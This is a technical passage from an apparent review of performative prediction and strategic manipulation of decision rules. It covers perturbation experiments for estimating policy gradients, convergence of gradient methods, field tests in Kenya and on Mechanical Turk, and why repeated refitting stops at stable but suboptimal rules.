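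(average payoff of the + group − average payoff of the − group) / 2h

The coin tosses give both groups the same mix of types, apart from chance. If each agent responds only to its own rule, the two averages estimate Π(β + h) and Π(β − h), and the ratio approximates the slope of Π. With several parameters, each parameter's coin tosses are independent of the others, so the effects of the other parameters' tosses largely average out.

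This comparison captures both the direct and indirect effects because the agent learns the personal rule before reporting. In PREDICTION at β₁ = 1 and β₀ = −0.75, the true slope of the objective in β₁ is −0.75. If the platform announces a weight of 1.1 to half the producers and 0.9 to the rest, the first group inflates its clicks more, and its average squared error is 1.309, compared with 1.153 in the second group. The estimated slope is therefore −(1.309 − 1.153)/0.2 = −0.78.

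Now suppose the platform announces a weight of 1 to everyone but secretly applies 1.1 or 0.9. The reports stay the same, and the average errors are about 1.243 and 1.168. The estimated slope is −0.375, which is the direct effect alone. Announcing the perturbation adds the indirect effect, also −0.375, and a small approximation error.

Randomising the treatment itself after agents have reported has the same limitation as the secret version, because they have already decided what to report.

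The regression also works when individual reports jump, as in COUPON. The customers who switch change the average payoff of the + group, so the regression includes their effect, while the formula that averages individual derivatives omits it. The planner can also measure the total slope at a cutoff where the direct effect doesn't exist.

### How large should the perturbations be?

When h is small, the two groups' rules are nearly identical, so chance differences between agents outweigh the effect of the rule. Increasing h reduces this problem, but the estimate is then the average slope over a wider range instead of the slope at β.

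In Theorem 1 of Munro's February 2021 version, the estimated gradient converges in probability to the true one as n grows if h = cn^(−α), with α strictly between 0 and ½. The error from curvature vanishes because h shrinks to zero (α > 0), and the noise vanishes because h shrinks more slowly than 1/√n (α < ½). The printed proof uses bounded higher derivatives, which the paper's assumptions don't guarantee, but the conclusion holds with one continuous derivative if the payoffs near β have bounded variance.

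The best rate for h depends on how smooth Π is. If it has three bounded derivatives, a Taylor expansion gives

[Π(β + h) − Π(β − h)] / 2h = Π′(β) + (h²/6)Π‴(β) + smaller terms

The planner perturbs in both directions so that the h² terms in the two expansions cancel. The remaining bias is of order h², and the sampling variance is of order 1/(nh²). The mean squared error is therefore roughly Bh⁴ + V/(nh²) for some constants B and V. This is smallest when h is proportional to n^(−1/6). The typical error in the slope is then of order n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many agents.

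In PREDICTION at β₁ = 1 and β₀ = −0.75, the bias in the β₁ slope is exactly 3h² in size. With a million producers, the errors are:

| h | Error from curvature | Standard error from sampling | Typical total error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.08 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.033 |
| 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.010 | 0.27 |

The best h is close to 0.08. With only 1,000 producers, the batch size in Munro's simulation of this example, the best h is about 0.25 and the typical error is about 0.38, which is half the slope. With batches this small, a planner can't rely on any single step and has to let the errors average out over many steps.

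The planner can reduce the noise by adding an intercept to the regression, as Wager and Xu do. Without one, the standard error depends on the average squared payoff, so a large constant part of the payoff adds noise. In COUPON at a = 0.5, the average squared profit is 50, while the variance of profit is about 18.4. The regression without an intercept therefore needs about 2.7 times as many customers for the same precision. With an intercept and h = 0.1, the firm needs about 180,000 customers to estimate the true slope of 0.625 with a standard error of 0.1.

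This firm could estimate the slope much better with a larger h. Profit in COUPON is quadratic in a, so the centred difference has no bias at any h. The firm could set h = 0.5, giving half the customers no coupon and the other half a coupon with certainty. The difference in average profit, $5.625 − $5, is exactly the slope at a = 0.5, and with 10,000 customers the standard error would be about 0.08. However, the firm cannot know beforehand that profit is quadratic.

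Large perturbations also cost money while the experiment runs. Wager and Xu prove that in their model this cost is at most proportional to h², because near any rule the gains from moving one way roughly cancel the losses from moving the other. At the optimum in PREDICTION, perturbations raise the average squared error by about 4.2h². With h = 0.08, the increase is 0.027, or about 2.4%. *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (2021) also uses random price changes that average zero and shrink as the sample grows, and says that larger fluctuations could harm the customer experience too much.

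Perturbations can also take the rule outside the permitted range. Under the best COUPON rule, people who buy at once get a coupon with probability 0, and the firm can't announce a probability of −0.05. To perturb this probability by 0.05 in both directions, the firm must keep the central value at 0.05 or more, which costs about $0.03 per customer.

### Optimisation without derivatives

Engineers and computer scientists have long optimised functions that they can evaluate but not differentiate. The obvious approach changes one parameter at a time, which takes 2K evaluations for K parameters. James Spall's simultaneous perturbation method changes all of them at once in random directions and needs only two evaluations.

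One evaluation of the objective can be enough to estimate the gradient. Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan (2004), in *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting*, consider a company that sets its advertising budget each week and sees only that week's profit. With one parameter, the company can toss a coin to decide whether to move the budget up or down by δ, then multiply the profit by the sign of the move and divide by δ. The result is very noisy, but its average over the two outcomes is the centred difference. With more parameters, the company picks a random direction, and the average is the gradient of a slightly smoothed version of the profit function. *Distributed Online Convex Optimization with Efficient Communication* (2026) still uses this estimator for learners who see only their losses.

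Each agent in Munro's experiment provides one such estimate, and the regression essentially averages the n estimates. Flaxman and colleagues also keep the central choice inside a set slightly smaller than the permitted range, so that perturbed choices stay within that range.

*On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Shamir, 2012) analyses an almost identical method, which also uses random signs and steps that shrink like 1/t. With N evaluations, each giving one noisy value, the best achievable error in the objective is of order K/√N for strongly convex functions whose gradients don't change too fast, and K²/N for quadratic ones. The quadratic rate is better because, as in COUPON, evaluations far from the current point have less noise relative to the signal and cause no bias.

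These rates agree with a direct calculation for the regression when K is fixed. Near an interior optimum, the loss in the objective is proportional to the square of the error in the gradient.

| Smoothness of Π | Best h | Error in the gradient | Loss in the objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gradient changes at a limited rate | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/2) |
| third derivatives also bounded | n^(−1/6) | n^(−1/3) | n^(−2/3) |
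| quadratic | fixed | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1) |

Under both of Shamir's rates, the number of evaluations needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of K, the number of parameters. The perturbation experiment shows why. One factor of K comes from the noise in the gradient, which adds up over K coefficients. The other comes from the distance between each agent's rule and the central one, which is h√K, so h has to shrink like 1/√K to keep that distance fixed. By this reckoning, a planner who moves from a rule with two parameters to one with a separate treatment probability for each of 100 reports needs 2,500 times as many agents.

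Evaluating the function in pairs reduces this burden. *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) shows that a method that can evaluate the same random function at two points has an error of order √(K/k) after k steps. Subtracting one value from the other removes the noise they share. Munro's February 2021 version cites this work in support of faster convergence, since each batch gives many evaluations. But the planner never observes the same agent's payoff under two rules, because each agent sees only one, so differences between agents remain in the estimate.

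A batch removes noise that all its agents share. Wager and Xu give the example of a ride-hailing platform that pays drivers one rate on a rainy day and another on a sunny day. The weather may affect profit far more than the change in pay. If two groups of drivers get slightly different rates on the same day, both face the same weather, and its direct effect on the average cancels when the groups are compared.

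In simulations, Wager and Xu compared this approach with setting a single random payment for everyone each day and fitting a curve to the daily profits. Over 200 days, the average daily shortfall from the best fixed payment was 0.025 with individual perturbations and at best 0.57 with the other approach, across several lengths of its learning phase. Because their suppliers compete for the same demand, Wager and Xu also need a model of the market to turn the regression coefficient into a gradient. Munro can regress the payoff directly because one agent's rule doesn't affect another agent's result.

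### Does the procedure converge?

Munro's Theorem 2 assumes that Π is σ-strongly concave, that its gradient is never longer than M, and that η is greater than 1/σ. It states that for any fixed rule β and any number of periods T,

(1/T) Σ t[Π(β) − Π(β̂ᵗ)] ≤ ηM²/2

with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows. Here β̂ᵗ is the rule after t updates and the sum runs from t = 1 to T. The weight t means that a shortfall late in the process counts for more. Corollary 1 states that, also with probability approaching 1,

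‖β* − β̂ᵀ‖² ≤ 2ηM²/(σT)

where β* is the best rule.

Munro calls this a linear rate, meaning that the bound shrinks like 1/T. In optimisation, "linear" usually means that the distance shrinks by a constant factor each round, as in a theorem on repeated refitting that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present. If the distance halves each round, for example, ten rounds reduce it about a thousandfold. Under Corollary 1, running a thousand times as many rounds reduces the bound on the squared distance a thousandfold, but the bound on the distance itself only about 32-fold.

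The bound can be very loose. For example, the objective −(β − 3)² on the range from 0 to 6 has σ = 2 and M = 6. With η = 0.6 and exact gradients, the procedure starts at 1 and moves to 3.4, 3.08 and 3.032. Its squared distance from the optimum after these three steps is about 0.001, while the corollary's bound is 7.2.

The planner doesn't know σ, so meeting the condition on η is partly guesswork. With η = 0.025 in the same example, after 1,000 steps the policy is still more than half its original distance from the optimum, because the steps shrink before it gets there.

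Both results fix T and let n go to infinity, so they describe the limit without sampling noise and don't give a batch size for a given number of periods. With finite batches, the shrinking steps can average out the noise over time, but the bias from h won't fall unless h also shrinks. This bias is small in PREDICTION with h = 0.25, where the average update is zero at β₁ ≈ 0.794 instead of 0.805.

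The assumptions of Theorem 2 can hold together only if the rule stays in a bounded set. Without this limit, the procedure can diverge. For example, the function −β² − β⁴ is strongly concave with σ = 2, but with η = 1 and exact gradients, the procedure goes from β = 2 to −34, then to about 105,000, and never converges. If the planner instead moves any rule outside the range from −3 to 3 back to the nearest end, the procedure alternates between the two ends for almost 40 steps and then converges to the optimum. Wager and Xu's version of the theorem includes such a range, but Munro's algorithm does not.

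Munro's printed proof of Theorem 2 contains a sign error. Strong concavity keeps the objective below a downward parabola, but the proof adds the parabola's squared term instead of subtracting it. The inequality with a plus sign is true but too weak for the next step, where the negative term has to cancel another term. Wager and Xu's proof, on which Munro's is based, has the correct sign, so the error is easy to fix.

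The proof of Corollary 1 has a more substantial gap. The theorem bounds a weighted sum of squared distances from the optimum over all periods, but the proof assumes that the last rule is at least as close to the optimum as the weighted average implies. This can fail because a sequence can be close to the optimum in most periods and far from it at the end. The argument does work for the weighted average of the rules, 2/(T(T + 1)) times the sum of tβ̂ᵗ, which Wager and Xu bound in their own corollary.

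The corollary's conclusion can be rescued for the last rule by a different argument. Let e_t be the squared distance from the optimum after t steps. With exact gradients no longer than M, strong concavity gives

e_t ≤ (1 − 4ησ/(t + 1)) e_(t−1) + 4η²M²/(t + 1)²

The first part shrinks the old distance, and the second limits how far a step can overshoot. The recursion then gives a bound no larger than the one in Corollary 1, so on a bounded set, with large enough batches, the final rule converges at the stated rate.

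### A test with survey respondents

Munro tried the method in a survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. The aim was to use a linear rule to predict respondents' incomes from their age, education and car ownership. The first page asked for income and age, and the second asked for education and car ownership. Respondents couldn't go back to the first page.

In the baseline survey, 100 respondents got a fixed fee and had no reason to lie. In the later surveys, the second page offered a bonus that rose with the respondent's predicted income. The page updated the bonus as people chose their answers, so they could see which answers paid more. They had already reported their income and age before the bonus appeared, so it gave them a reason to exaggerate only their education and car ownership.

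The planner's first rule came from the baseline data. Munro then estimated the gradient by applying perturbed rules to 400 respondents, took one gradient step, and tested the rules on groups of 400. The weight on car ownership fell from 17.9 to 9.0, as expected for an answer that is easy to fake. The weight on education rose, which was unexpected because respondents could exaggerate that too.

The average squared error was lowest when respondents had no incentive to lie, and highest when they had one and the baseline rule was used. The adjusted rule's error was in between, so the step removed part of the error that manipulation had added.

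This is encouraging but weak evidence for the method. One step can't show that the procedure converges, and Munro chose a different step size for each characteristic, which the algorithm doesn't do. How much each weight changed therefore partly reflects those choices.

The estimated gradients also have no standard errors, and 400 respondents is a small sample for estimating them. If prediction errors are roughly normal, a slope is two standard errors from zero only if raising that weight by h changes the average squared error by about 17%. The rise in the education weight could easily be noise. It could also be real. For example, if less educated respondents were more likely to claim a car they didn't own, a higher weight on education would offset some of the resulting overprediction.

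The baseline rule is a noisy estimate from 100 people. A gradient step on 400 new respondents could therefore improve it even if everyone told the truth, by correcting sampling error in the original weights. A larger baseline sample, or a control group that went through the same gradient step without the bonus, would help separate this improvement from the gain due to anticipating manipulation.

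## What does estimation without a behavioural model still assume?

The perturbation experiment needs no model of behaviour because it estimates only the slope of the objective at the current rule. It still relies on assumptions about how the planner varies the rule, when agents respond and what the planner can observe.

### Three different things to estimate

A planner could try to estimate the gradient ∇Π(β), the response function x(β, θ), or the aggregate distribution of reports, which is the share of agents who make each report at each value of β.

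The aggregate distribution isn't enough to recover the response function. In COUPON, a share a/2 of always-buyers imitate reluctant buyers. This could be because each always-buyer has a fixed cost of imitation, or because each imitates at random with probability a/2. A customer who imitates at a = 0.4 would certainly imitate at a = 0.6 if costs are fixed, but would do so with probability 30% if the choice is random. A firm that shows each customer one rule can't distinguish these cases, but it doesn't need to, because average profit is the same in both.

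The aggregate distribution doesn't determine the gradient either, since the same rise in the number of switchers lowers profit in COUPON and raises it in the upgrade example.

The regression needs only each agent's payoff and perturbation. The firm has to see whether a customer left an item in the cart to apply the rule, but it could delete that record before running the regression. The firm doesn't need to know agents' utilities, their costs or the distribution of types, or to estimate the treatment effect separately.

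The method doesn't assume that agents are rational. In one example in Munro's 2023 version, agents act as if report A always led to treatment, whatever probability the planner announces. If always-buyers in COUPON behaved this way, half of them would imitate at every a, and average profit would be 5 + 0.625a. The best a would then be 1, because lowering the probability would not discourage anyone from imitating. The regression would estimate a slope of 0.625 at every a and lead the firm to the right rule, even if the firm didn't know that customers misread the probability.

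Estimation also doesn't require that a report affect the outcome only through the treatment. Munro notes that the 2023 estimation procedure still works if the rule changes outcomes directly, and the same is true of the perturbation regression. For example, if a stronger incentive makes students study for an entrance test and learn the subject, their better results raise the average payoff in their group, and the estimated slope includes that gain.

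### Why randomising the treatment is not enough

In the February 2021 version, Munro points out that a seller can't find the best personalised prices by randomising prices alone. The seller has to randomise how prices depend on customers' data. A comparison of two populations in COUPON proves the point.

In the usual population, always-buyers' imitation costs range uniformly from $0 to $10. In the other, they all exceed $5, so no always-buyer ever imitates. Suppose the firm gives every customer a coupon with the same probability p, whatever they do with their cart. Imitation then brings no extra chance of a coupon, so nobody imitates in either population, and the firm sees the following:

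| | Left item in cart | Bought at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of customers | 50% | 50% |
| Average profit with a coupon | $3.75 | $5 |
| Average profit without a coupon | $0 | $10 |

For every p, the two populations produce data with exactly the same distribution. Any method of analysis must therefore make the same recommendation for both, apart from chance. But if only people who leave items in their carts can get coupons, average profit is

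5 + 1.875a − 1.25a² in the usual population, and

5 + 1.875a in the population where nobody imitates.

The best values of a are 0.75 and 1. No method can find both from these data, however many customers take part.

The same data could also come from a population in which every always-buyer can imitate for a few cents. Giving a coupon for every item left in a cart would then earn only $4.375 per customer, less than the $5 from offering no coupons. So we can't even tell from the experiment whether targeting is worthwhile.

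The firm can tell the first two populations apart by announcing a = 0.7 to some customers and a = 0.8 to others, with no coupons for people who buy immediately. In the usual population, the firm earns $5.70 per customer from both groups, so the slope is zero. In the population where nobody imitates, it earns about $6.31 per customer at a = 0.7 and $6.50 at a = 0.8, so the slope is 1.875.

Small perturbations around a uniform rule wouldn't have been enough, because the indirect effect is zero at such a rule. The firm has to make the coupon depend noticeably on the cart before it can learn how much imitation this causes.

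### Agents have to know their own rule

The regression captures the indirect effect only if agents learn about their personal rule and respond to it before the planner measures the results. Suppose customers have fully adjusted to the central rule but have made only half of their response to the personal perturbations when the firm measures profit. The estimated slope is then 1.875 − 1.25a − 0.625a, which is zero at a = 1 instead of a = 0.75, so the firm would end up with the rule it might have chosen by ignoring imitation.

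The same would happen if customers learned about coupons from friends or websites, because they would know only the average rule, as with the secret perturbations described earlier.

People may also respond only to perturbations large enough to notice, but the theory of the perturbation experiment requires h to shrink as the sample grows. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) reports that people in focus groups for the Kenyan field experiment mentioned earlier had trouble with decimals. The researchers therefore rounded the rules, offering, for example, 3 shillings for every 10 texts instead of 0.3 shillings per text. This rounding would erase a perturbation from 0.30 to 0.31.

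Agents can take a long time to respond fully to a new policy. Kehrenberg and colleagues contrast traffic, which may settle within hours of a change in navigation advice, with loan applicants, who may take years to work out how a new credit model treats them. When responses are slow, a planner who can learn only from real deployments may take impractically long to find a good rule, and Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution.

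Munro's 2023 version deals with learning by giving every agent in a period the same rule. Agents then have time to learn about it together and respond, which would be much harder if each faced a different rule. They must still finish learning before the planner measures outcomes.

The drawback is that shared noise, such as the weather in the ride-hailing example, no longer cancels. Suppose average profit varies from week to week with a standard deviation of $0.30 for reasons unrelated to coupons. In COUPON, a = 0.6 earns $0.125 more per customer than a = 0.4. If the firm tries one rule each week, the difference between two weeks has a standard error of about $0.42, however many customers visit. The firm would need about 46 pairs of weeks to bring the standard error down to half the true difference.

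Munro suggests a compromise in which the planner assigns rules to whole clusters of agents, such as towns, and agents learn only from others in their cluster. The planner can then test several rules at once, though differences between clusters add noise.

### What else the experiment needs

As in earlier sections, the average payoff must change smoothly near the current rule, and one agent's rule must not affect another agent's result.

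Estimation without a behavioural model still assumes that agents do not try to influence future rules. The fresh batches in Munro's 2021 version rule this out, while the 2023 version assumes that agents think only about the current period. The assumption is reasonable for small customers, because in a batch of 10,000 with h = 0.1, changing the profit from one customer by $5 moves the estimated slope by only 0.005. But a publisher with thousands of posts on the platform in PREDICTION might stop inflating clicks while the platform tests a higher weight, so that the weight looks accurate and the platform adopts it.

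Returning agents are a problem even if they aren't this calculating, because their current behaviour may depend on rules they faced earlier. To guard against this, Björkegren and colleagues never gave a challenge with the formula hidden to a participant who had already seen the formula for predicting the same characteristic, such as income.

The planner also has to observe the payoff soon enough to use it. A lender may wait years to find out who defaults. Some objectives can't be observed at all. Lowering a from 1 to 0.75 in COUPON raises profit by $0.08 per customer, but it lowers customers' average utility from $2.50 to about $1.76. (Munro's table gives 1.875 for the lower figure, but the paper's utility function implies 1.76.) A firm that cared about customers couldn't include this loss in its regression, because it doesn't observe their cost of imitation. It could use the envelope theorem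 to find the slope of their utility without knowing that cost, but only by assuming that customers respond optimally, which it didn't need to assume when it cared only about profit.

Finally, the experiment needs enough data for each parameter, which, at the rates given earlier, makes it expensive for rules with many parameters.

### Why local slopes say little about distant rules

Suppose the firm in COUPON has tried every a from 0 to 0.3, with b = 0 and unlimited data. It has learned that 15% of always-buyers have imitation costs spread evenly between $0 and $1.50. It knows nothing about the other 85%, except that their costs are higher. Three possibilities fit the data equally well:

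| Imitation costs of the other 85% | Best a | Profit at the best a | Profit at a = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| spread evenly from $1.50 to $10 | 0.75 | $5.70 | $5.625 |
| all above $5 | 1 | $6.50 | $6.50 |
| all just above $1.50 | about 0.3 | about $5.45 | $4.375 |

Gradient ascent handles this by measuring the slope again after every step, but that doesn't help a planner who wants to know today how a very different rule would perform. Munro accepts this limitation in the February 2021 version, where the aim is to find the best policy rather than to predict the results of other policies. A single experiment that tried rules across the whole range would need an infeasibly large sample unless the planner made strict assumptions about behaviour.

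### Estimating the cost of manipulation in Kenya

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) assumes that the cost of changing behaviour is quadratic. If one more unit of behaviour j earns a person β_j, and changing that behaviour by d costs ½c_j d², then the person changes it by β_j/c_j. This is the response in PREDICTION, with γ = 1/c. In the full model, changing one behaviour can also raise or lower the cost of changing others, and some people can be better at manipulation than others.

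The planner can then estimate the costs and use them to predict the response to any linear rule, including untried ones. Björkegren and colleagues choose the rule that would predict best after people respond to it.

Researchers tested the method with 1,557 people in Kenya, who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. Each week, the app randomly assigned participants to different challenges. In control weeks, participants had no incentive to change their behaviour. In simple challenges, they earned or lost money for one behaviour, such as 3 shillings for every text sent in the evening. The amount per action was chosen at random from six values, two of them negative. In complex challenges, a reward of up to 1,000 shillings depended on the app's prediction about, for example, a participant's income. The researchers randomised whether the app used a standard or a manipulation-robust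 rule, and whether participants saw the formula, along with sliders that showed how different behaviour would change their payment.

The quadratic model still needs the variation in the rule that the COUPON proof shows to be necessary, and the simple challenges provide it. Björkegren and colleagues (2026) state that they need random variation in the reward for each behaviour whose cost they want to estimate. With the model, they don't need to test combinations of rewards or measure the response again at every new rule.

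The estimates of how hard each behaviour is to manipulate are mostly plausible. The same reward per action changes the number of texts people send about 14 times as much as the number of calls they make. Incoming calls are harder to manipulate than outgoing ones, and the variability of talk time is harder to manipulate than its average.

In the 2020 results, showing people the formula reduced predictive performance by an average of 23% under standard rules and about 8% under robust ones. This is good evidence for the method because it comes from people who faced the rules rather than from simulations.

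In the 2026 appendix, the fitted model predicts that showing people the formula raises the standard rule's typical error for income from $3.57 to $3.88, but raises the robust rule's only from $3.58 to $3.59. Neither rule's predicted error for intelligence changes much. The researchers also estimated costs by asking people hypothetical questions, which required no experimental rewards. A rule based on the answers has a predicted error of $3.64 for income, which achieves about 80% of the robust rule's improvement over the standard rule. These figures assume that the model is correct, so they can't be used to test it.

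Differences in people's ability to manipulate are harder to estimate than average manipulation costs. With only one week of data per person, Björkegren and colleagues estimated average costs similar to those from the full data. But their estimate of the parameter linking manipulation ability to personal characteristics averaged 0.22 across repeated samples, with a standard deviation of 0.98, while the full-data estimate was −0.083. This matters because these differences are what make manipulation harmful in PREDICTION.

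The model also assumes that doubling a reward doubles the response. This is a reasonable approximation for sending texts, but not for a decision such as whether to imitate a reluctant buyer, where someone may ignore a small reward and respond fully to a slightly larger one.

### Assuming the shape of the data

Another approach assumes a form for the aggregate distribution instead of modelling individual behaviour. Performative gradient descent (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) is one such method. Chen, Chen and Li (2024) explain in *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents* that the method's convergence guarantee assumes the data are normally distributed and only their mean responds to the rule. The planner estimates how much the mean changes with the rule by comparing data collected under different rules, then calculates the indirect effect from the formula for the normal density.

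In the earlier example with normal data, whose mean is εβ, the planner can calculate the gradient from ε and the average of z, and can estimate ε from the difference in average z between agents who face β + h and those who face β − h. With ε = 0.5, β = 0.2 and h = 0.1, regressing the losses directly on the perturbations takes about 40 times as many data points to reach the same precision.

The saving depends on the assumption that β changes only the mean. Suppose the variance also rises by 0.1 per unit of β. The true slope then contains an extra 0.05, which the method leaves out. It settles at β = 0 instead of the best value, −0.2, and more data won't correct the error. The direct regression would include the extra term even if the planner didn't know about it.

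Chen and colleagues also object that the method scales badly, because comparing rules in this way becomes difficult when the data have many dimensions.

### Optimising against a model that may be wrong

Lin and Zrnic accept that the model may be wrong and ask how much this harms the result. In their plug-in approach, as Kehrenberg and colleagues describe it, the planner tries a range of rules, fits a model of how the data respond, then finds the best rule under that model. The result contains statistical error, because the sample is finite, and misspecification error, because even the best version of the model may not match reality.

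If these errors together change no rule's predicted profit by more than E, the chosen rule earns at most 2E less than the best one. The chosen rule's predicted profit is at least as high as the best rule's, but the model may overstate the chosen rule's profit by up to E and understate the best rule's by up to E.

With a correct model, a firm can need much less data. Suppose the firm in COUPON knows that half its customers are reluctant buyers, knows how coupons affect profit from each group, and assumes that a share ka of always-buyers imitate. It can then estimate the best a with a standard error of about 0.04 by trying a = 1 on 1,000 customers. An error of that size reduces profit by about $0.002 per customer. The perturbation regression needed about 180,000 customers to estimate a single slope with a standard error of 0.1.

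If the model is wrong, the result can depend on which rules the firm tries. Suppose the true share of imitators is a²/2, while the firm still assumes ka. The best a is about 0.71, which earns $5.884 per customer. A firm that tries only a = 1 estimates k = 0.5 and chooses a = 0.75, which loses half a cent. A firm that spreads its trials evenly between 0 and 1 and fits the line by least squares estimates k = 0.375 and chooses a = 1, which loses $0.26. The wider experiment does worse because its fit includes low values of a, where few people imitate, and so underestimates imitation near a = 1.

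Kehrenberg and colleagues also describe a more cautious approach by Xue and Sun, who choose the rule with the best worst-case result over all response models close to the fitted one. This protects the planner against moderate errors in the model, but the planner has to decide how far from the fitted model the alternatives can be.

### Assuming that agents look only at their own options

Chen and colleagues reduce the amount of data needed by restricting what agents respond to. They divide each agent's characteristics into fixed ones, such as age, and a changeable one with a small number of possible values, such as a band of test scores. They assume an agent responds only to the probability of treatment at each value of the changeable characteristic, given the agent's fixed ones. A rule may have thousands of parameters, but an agent who can choose between five score bands responds to only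 five probabilities.

The planner trains a classifier, such as a neural network, to predict from these probabilities which value an agent will choose, then uses the classifier's derivatives to calculate the indirect effect. The classifier can represent many kinds of behaviour, so the planner doesn't have to specify a utility function.

The main advantage is that one rule provides a lot of variation, because agents with different fixed characteristics face different probabilities. Suppose a shop offers coupons for items left in carts, with probability 0.8 in cities and 0.4 in the countryside. It finds that 40% of urban always-buyers imitate, compared with 20% of rural ones. If location matters only through the coupon probability, the shop can conclude that imitation rises by half a percentage point for each percentage point of coupon probability, and that the best coupon probability is 0.75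 everywhere.

But perhaps city dwellers are more used to hunting for bargains, and the shares would stay at 40% and 20% whatever the probability. The best a would then be 1 in both places. Both explanations fit the same data, so the conclusion depends entirely on the assumption about location. Chen and colleagues recognise this identification problem and suggest solving it with random changes in the rule over time, which would reintroduce the variation that the perturbation experiment creates on purpose.

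In a simulation with 20 fixed characteristics and five values of the changeable one, the method reached an average policy value of 5.23. A cutoff rule that didn't account for agents' responses reached 2.92, and a version that predicted responses directly from the policy parameters reached only 2.76, partly because each round supplies just one new set of parameters. Agents' starting values in this simulation depend on their fixed characteristics, so those characteristics affect reports in a way the classifier doesn't account for. The good result therefore suggests that the method can tolerate some violation of its assumptions.

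However, raising the changeable characteristic itself improves outcomes in the simulation, and much of the gain comes from encouraging agents to do so. Chen and colleagues design the method for this kind of genuine effort. They assume that the average treatment effect among agents with given characteristics is the same under every rule, which isn't true when agents merely imitate each other. In COUPON, the average effect among people who leave items in their carts is $3.75 under equal treatment. The method would therefore value each new imitator at $3.75 per coupon, which would favour raising a, even though each coupon given to an imitator costs the firm $5.

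## What goes wrong if the planner simply refits the rule?

A planner who overlooks strategic behaviour collects some data, finds the rule that suits them best and deploys it. This is naive fitting. When people change their reports and the results disappoint, the obvious remedy is to collect new data and fit again. Repeated refitting does this round after round:

next β = the rule that would be best if everyone kept the reports they make under the current β

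Each refit treats the latest reports as fixed, so it takes account of the direct effect only. A rule that refitting leaves unchanged is a fixed point, which researchers in performative prediction call performatively stable. Unless the fixed point is at the edge of the permitted range, the direct effect there is zero:

E[ m · ∂w/∂β ] = 0

At the best rule, the direct and indirect effects sum to zero. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a rule can be optimal without being a fixed point, and vice versa.

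In COUPON, refitting does not raise profit. A naive firm sees that only reluctant buyers leave items in their carts, so it sets a = 1. Half of the always-buyers then start to imitate them, but a coupon for someone with an item in the cart still raises profit by $0.83 on average. Refitting therefore gives a = 1 again, and the firm keeps earning $5.625 per customer instead of the $5.703 it would earn at a = 0.75. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare fixed points to echo chambers, because the data that such a rule produces give the planner no reason to doubt it. They also distinguish learning, which means doing better on the current data, from steering, which means moving the data to where the planner can do better. Refitting involves only learning, so it misses the gain from lowering a to 0.75, which requires steering.

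### Refitting in the prediction example

In PREDICTION, the platform begins with unmanipulated clicks, and a regression of quality on clicks gives β₀ = 0 and β₁ = 1. Once the platform deploys this rule, producers inflate their clicks by 0.75 on average. The predictions are then too high by the same amount, and the average squared error is 1.75 instead of 1.

Suppose the platform now refits. Under a weight of β₁, reports have a variance of 1 + 0.1875β₁², and their covariance with quality is still 1. The new regression therefore gives a weight of

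1 / (1 + 0.1875β₁²)

Starting from 1, the weight goes to 0.842, then 0.883, then 0.873, and settles at about 0.875. It would settle there from any starting weight, because each refit reduces its distance from that value to at most 28% of what it was.

The best weight is lower, at about 0.805. At the fixed point, the direct effect on the loss is zero, but the indirect effect is 0.375β₁³, or about 0.25. A slightly lower weight would therefore reduce the loss. The platform can't learn this by refitting, because producers manipulate less only after it announces the lower weight.

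The table compares the exact errors, calculated from the earlier loss formula, with the simulation errors Munro reports in the February 2021 version.

| Method | Weight on clicks | Exact error | Simulated error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive fitting | 1 | 1.750 | 1.7448 |
| Repeated refitting | 0.875 | 1.125 | 1.1261 |
| Perturbation experiment | close to 0.805 | – | 1.1180 |
| Full information | 0.805 | 1.117 | 1.1176 |

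Refitting removes almost 99% of the naive rule's avoidable error. Most of the improvement comes from the intercept, since a platform that kept a weight of 1 but lowered β₀ to −0.75 would have an error of only 1.1875. The perturbation experiment reduces the error by just 0.008 more than refitting does, which may not justify showing each producer a different rule.

### When refitting settles down

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which refitting converges. They use the constants μ, L and ε from the earlier conditions for a convex loss, but with stricter requirements for μ and L. The loss must be strongly convex at every data point, not just on average, and L must bound how fast the gradient changes with the parameters as well as with the data.

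If ε is below μ/L, there is exactly one fixed point, and each refit multiplies the distance from it by at most εL/μ.

The proof compares G and G′, the rules obtained by refitting on the data that two rules, β and β′, produce. The average gradient at G is zero on the data from β. On the data from β′, its size is at most εL‖β − β′‖, because the two sets of data are at most ε‖β − β′‖ apart. But G′ minimises the loss on the data from β′, and the gradient of a strongly convex loss is at least μ times the distance from its minimum, so G is within (εL/μ)‖β − β′‖ of G′. When εL/μ is below 1, refitting brings any two rules closer together, and repeating it leads them all to the same point.

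Perdomo and colleagues show that refitting can fail to converge if any one of the conditions does not hold. Suppose β lies between −1 and 1, every data point z equals εβ, and the loss is zβ, which is convex but not strongly convex. If β starts slightly above zero, z is positive and the best response is β = −1. This makes z negative, so the next refit gives β = 1, and the rule alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is.

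Neither running example meets the conditions. In COUPON, μ is zero, as it is for any binary treatment with a separate probability for each report. In PREDICTION, the squared error on a single data point has no curvature along changes in β₀ and β₁ that leave the prediction the same. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, note that squared losses generally have this problem. Refitting still converges in PREDICTION, but we know this from the direct calculation, not the theorem.

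### How far a fixed point can be from the optimum

Perdomo and colleagues also limit the distance between a fixed point and an optimum. If moving a data point by d changes its loss by at most L_z d, the distance is at most

2L_z ε / μ

To see why, let D be the distance between the fixed point and the optimal rule. On the fixed point's data, strong convexity makes the optimal rule's loss at least ½μD² higher than the fixed point's. The optimal rule's loss on its own data is no higher than the fixed point's loss on the fixed point's data. The optimal rule's loss must therefore differ between the two sets of data by at least ½μD², and it can differ by at most L_z εD. Dividing by D gives the bound.

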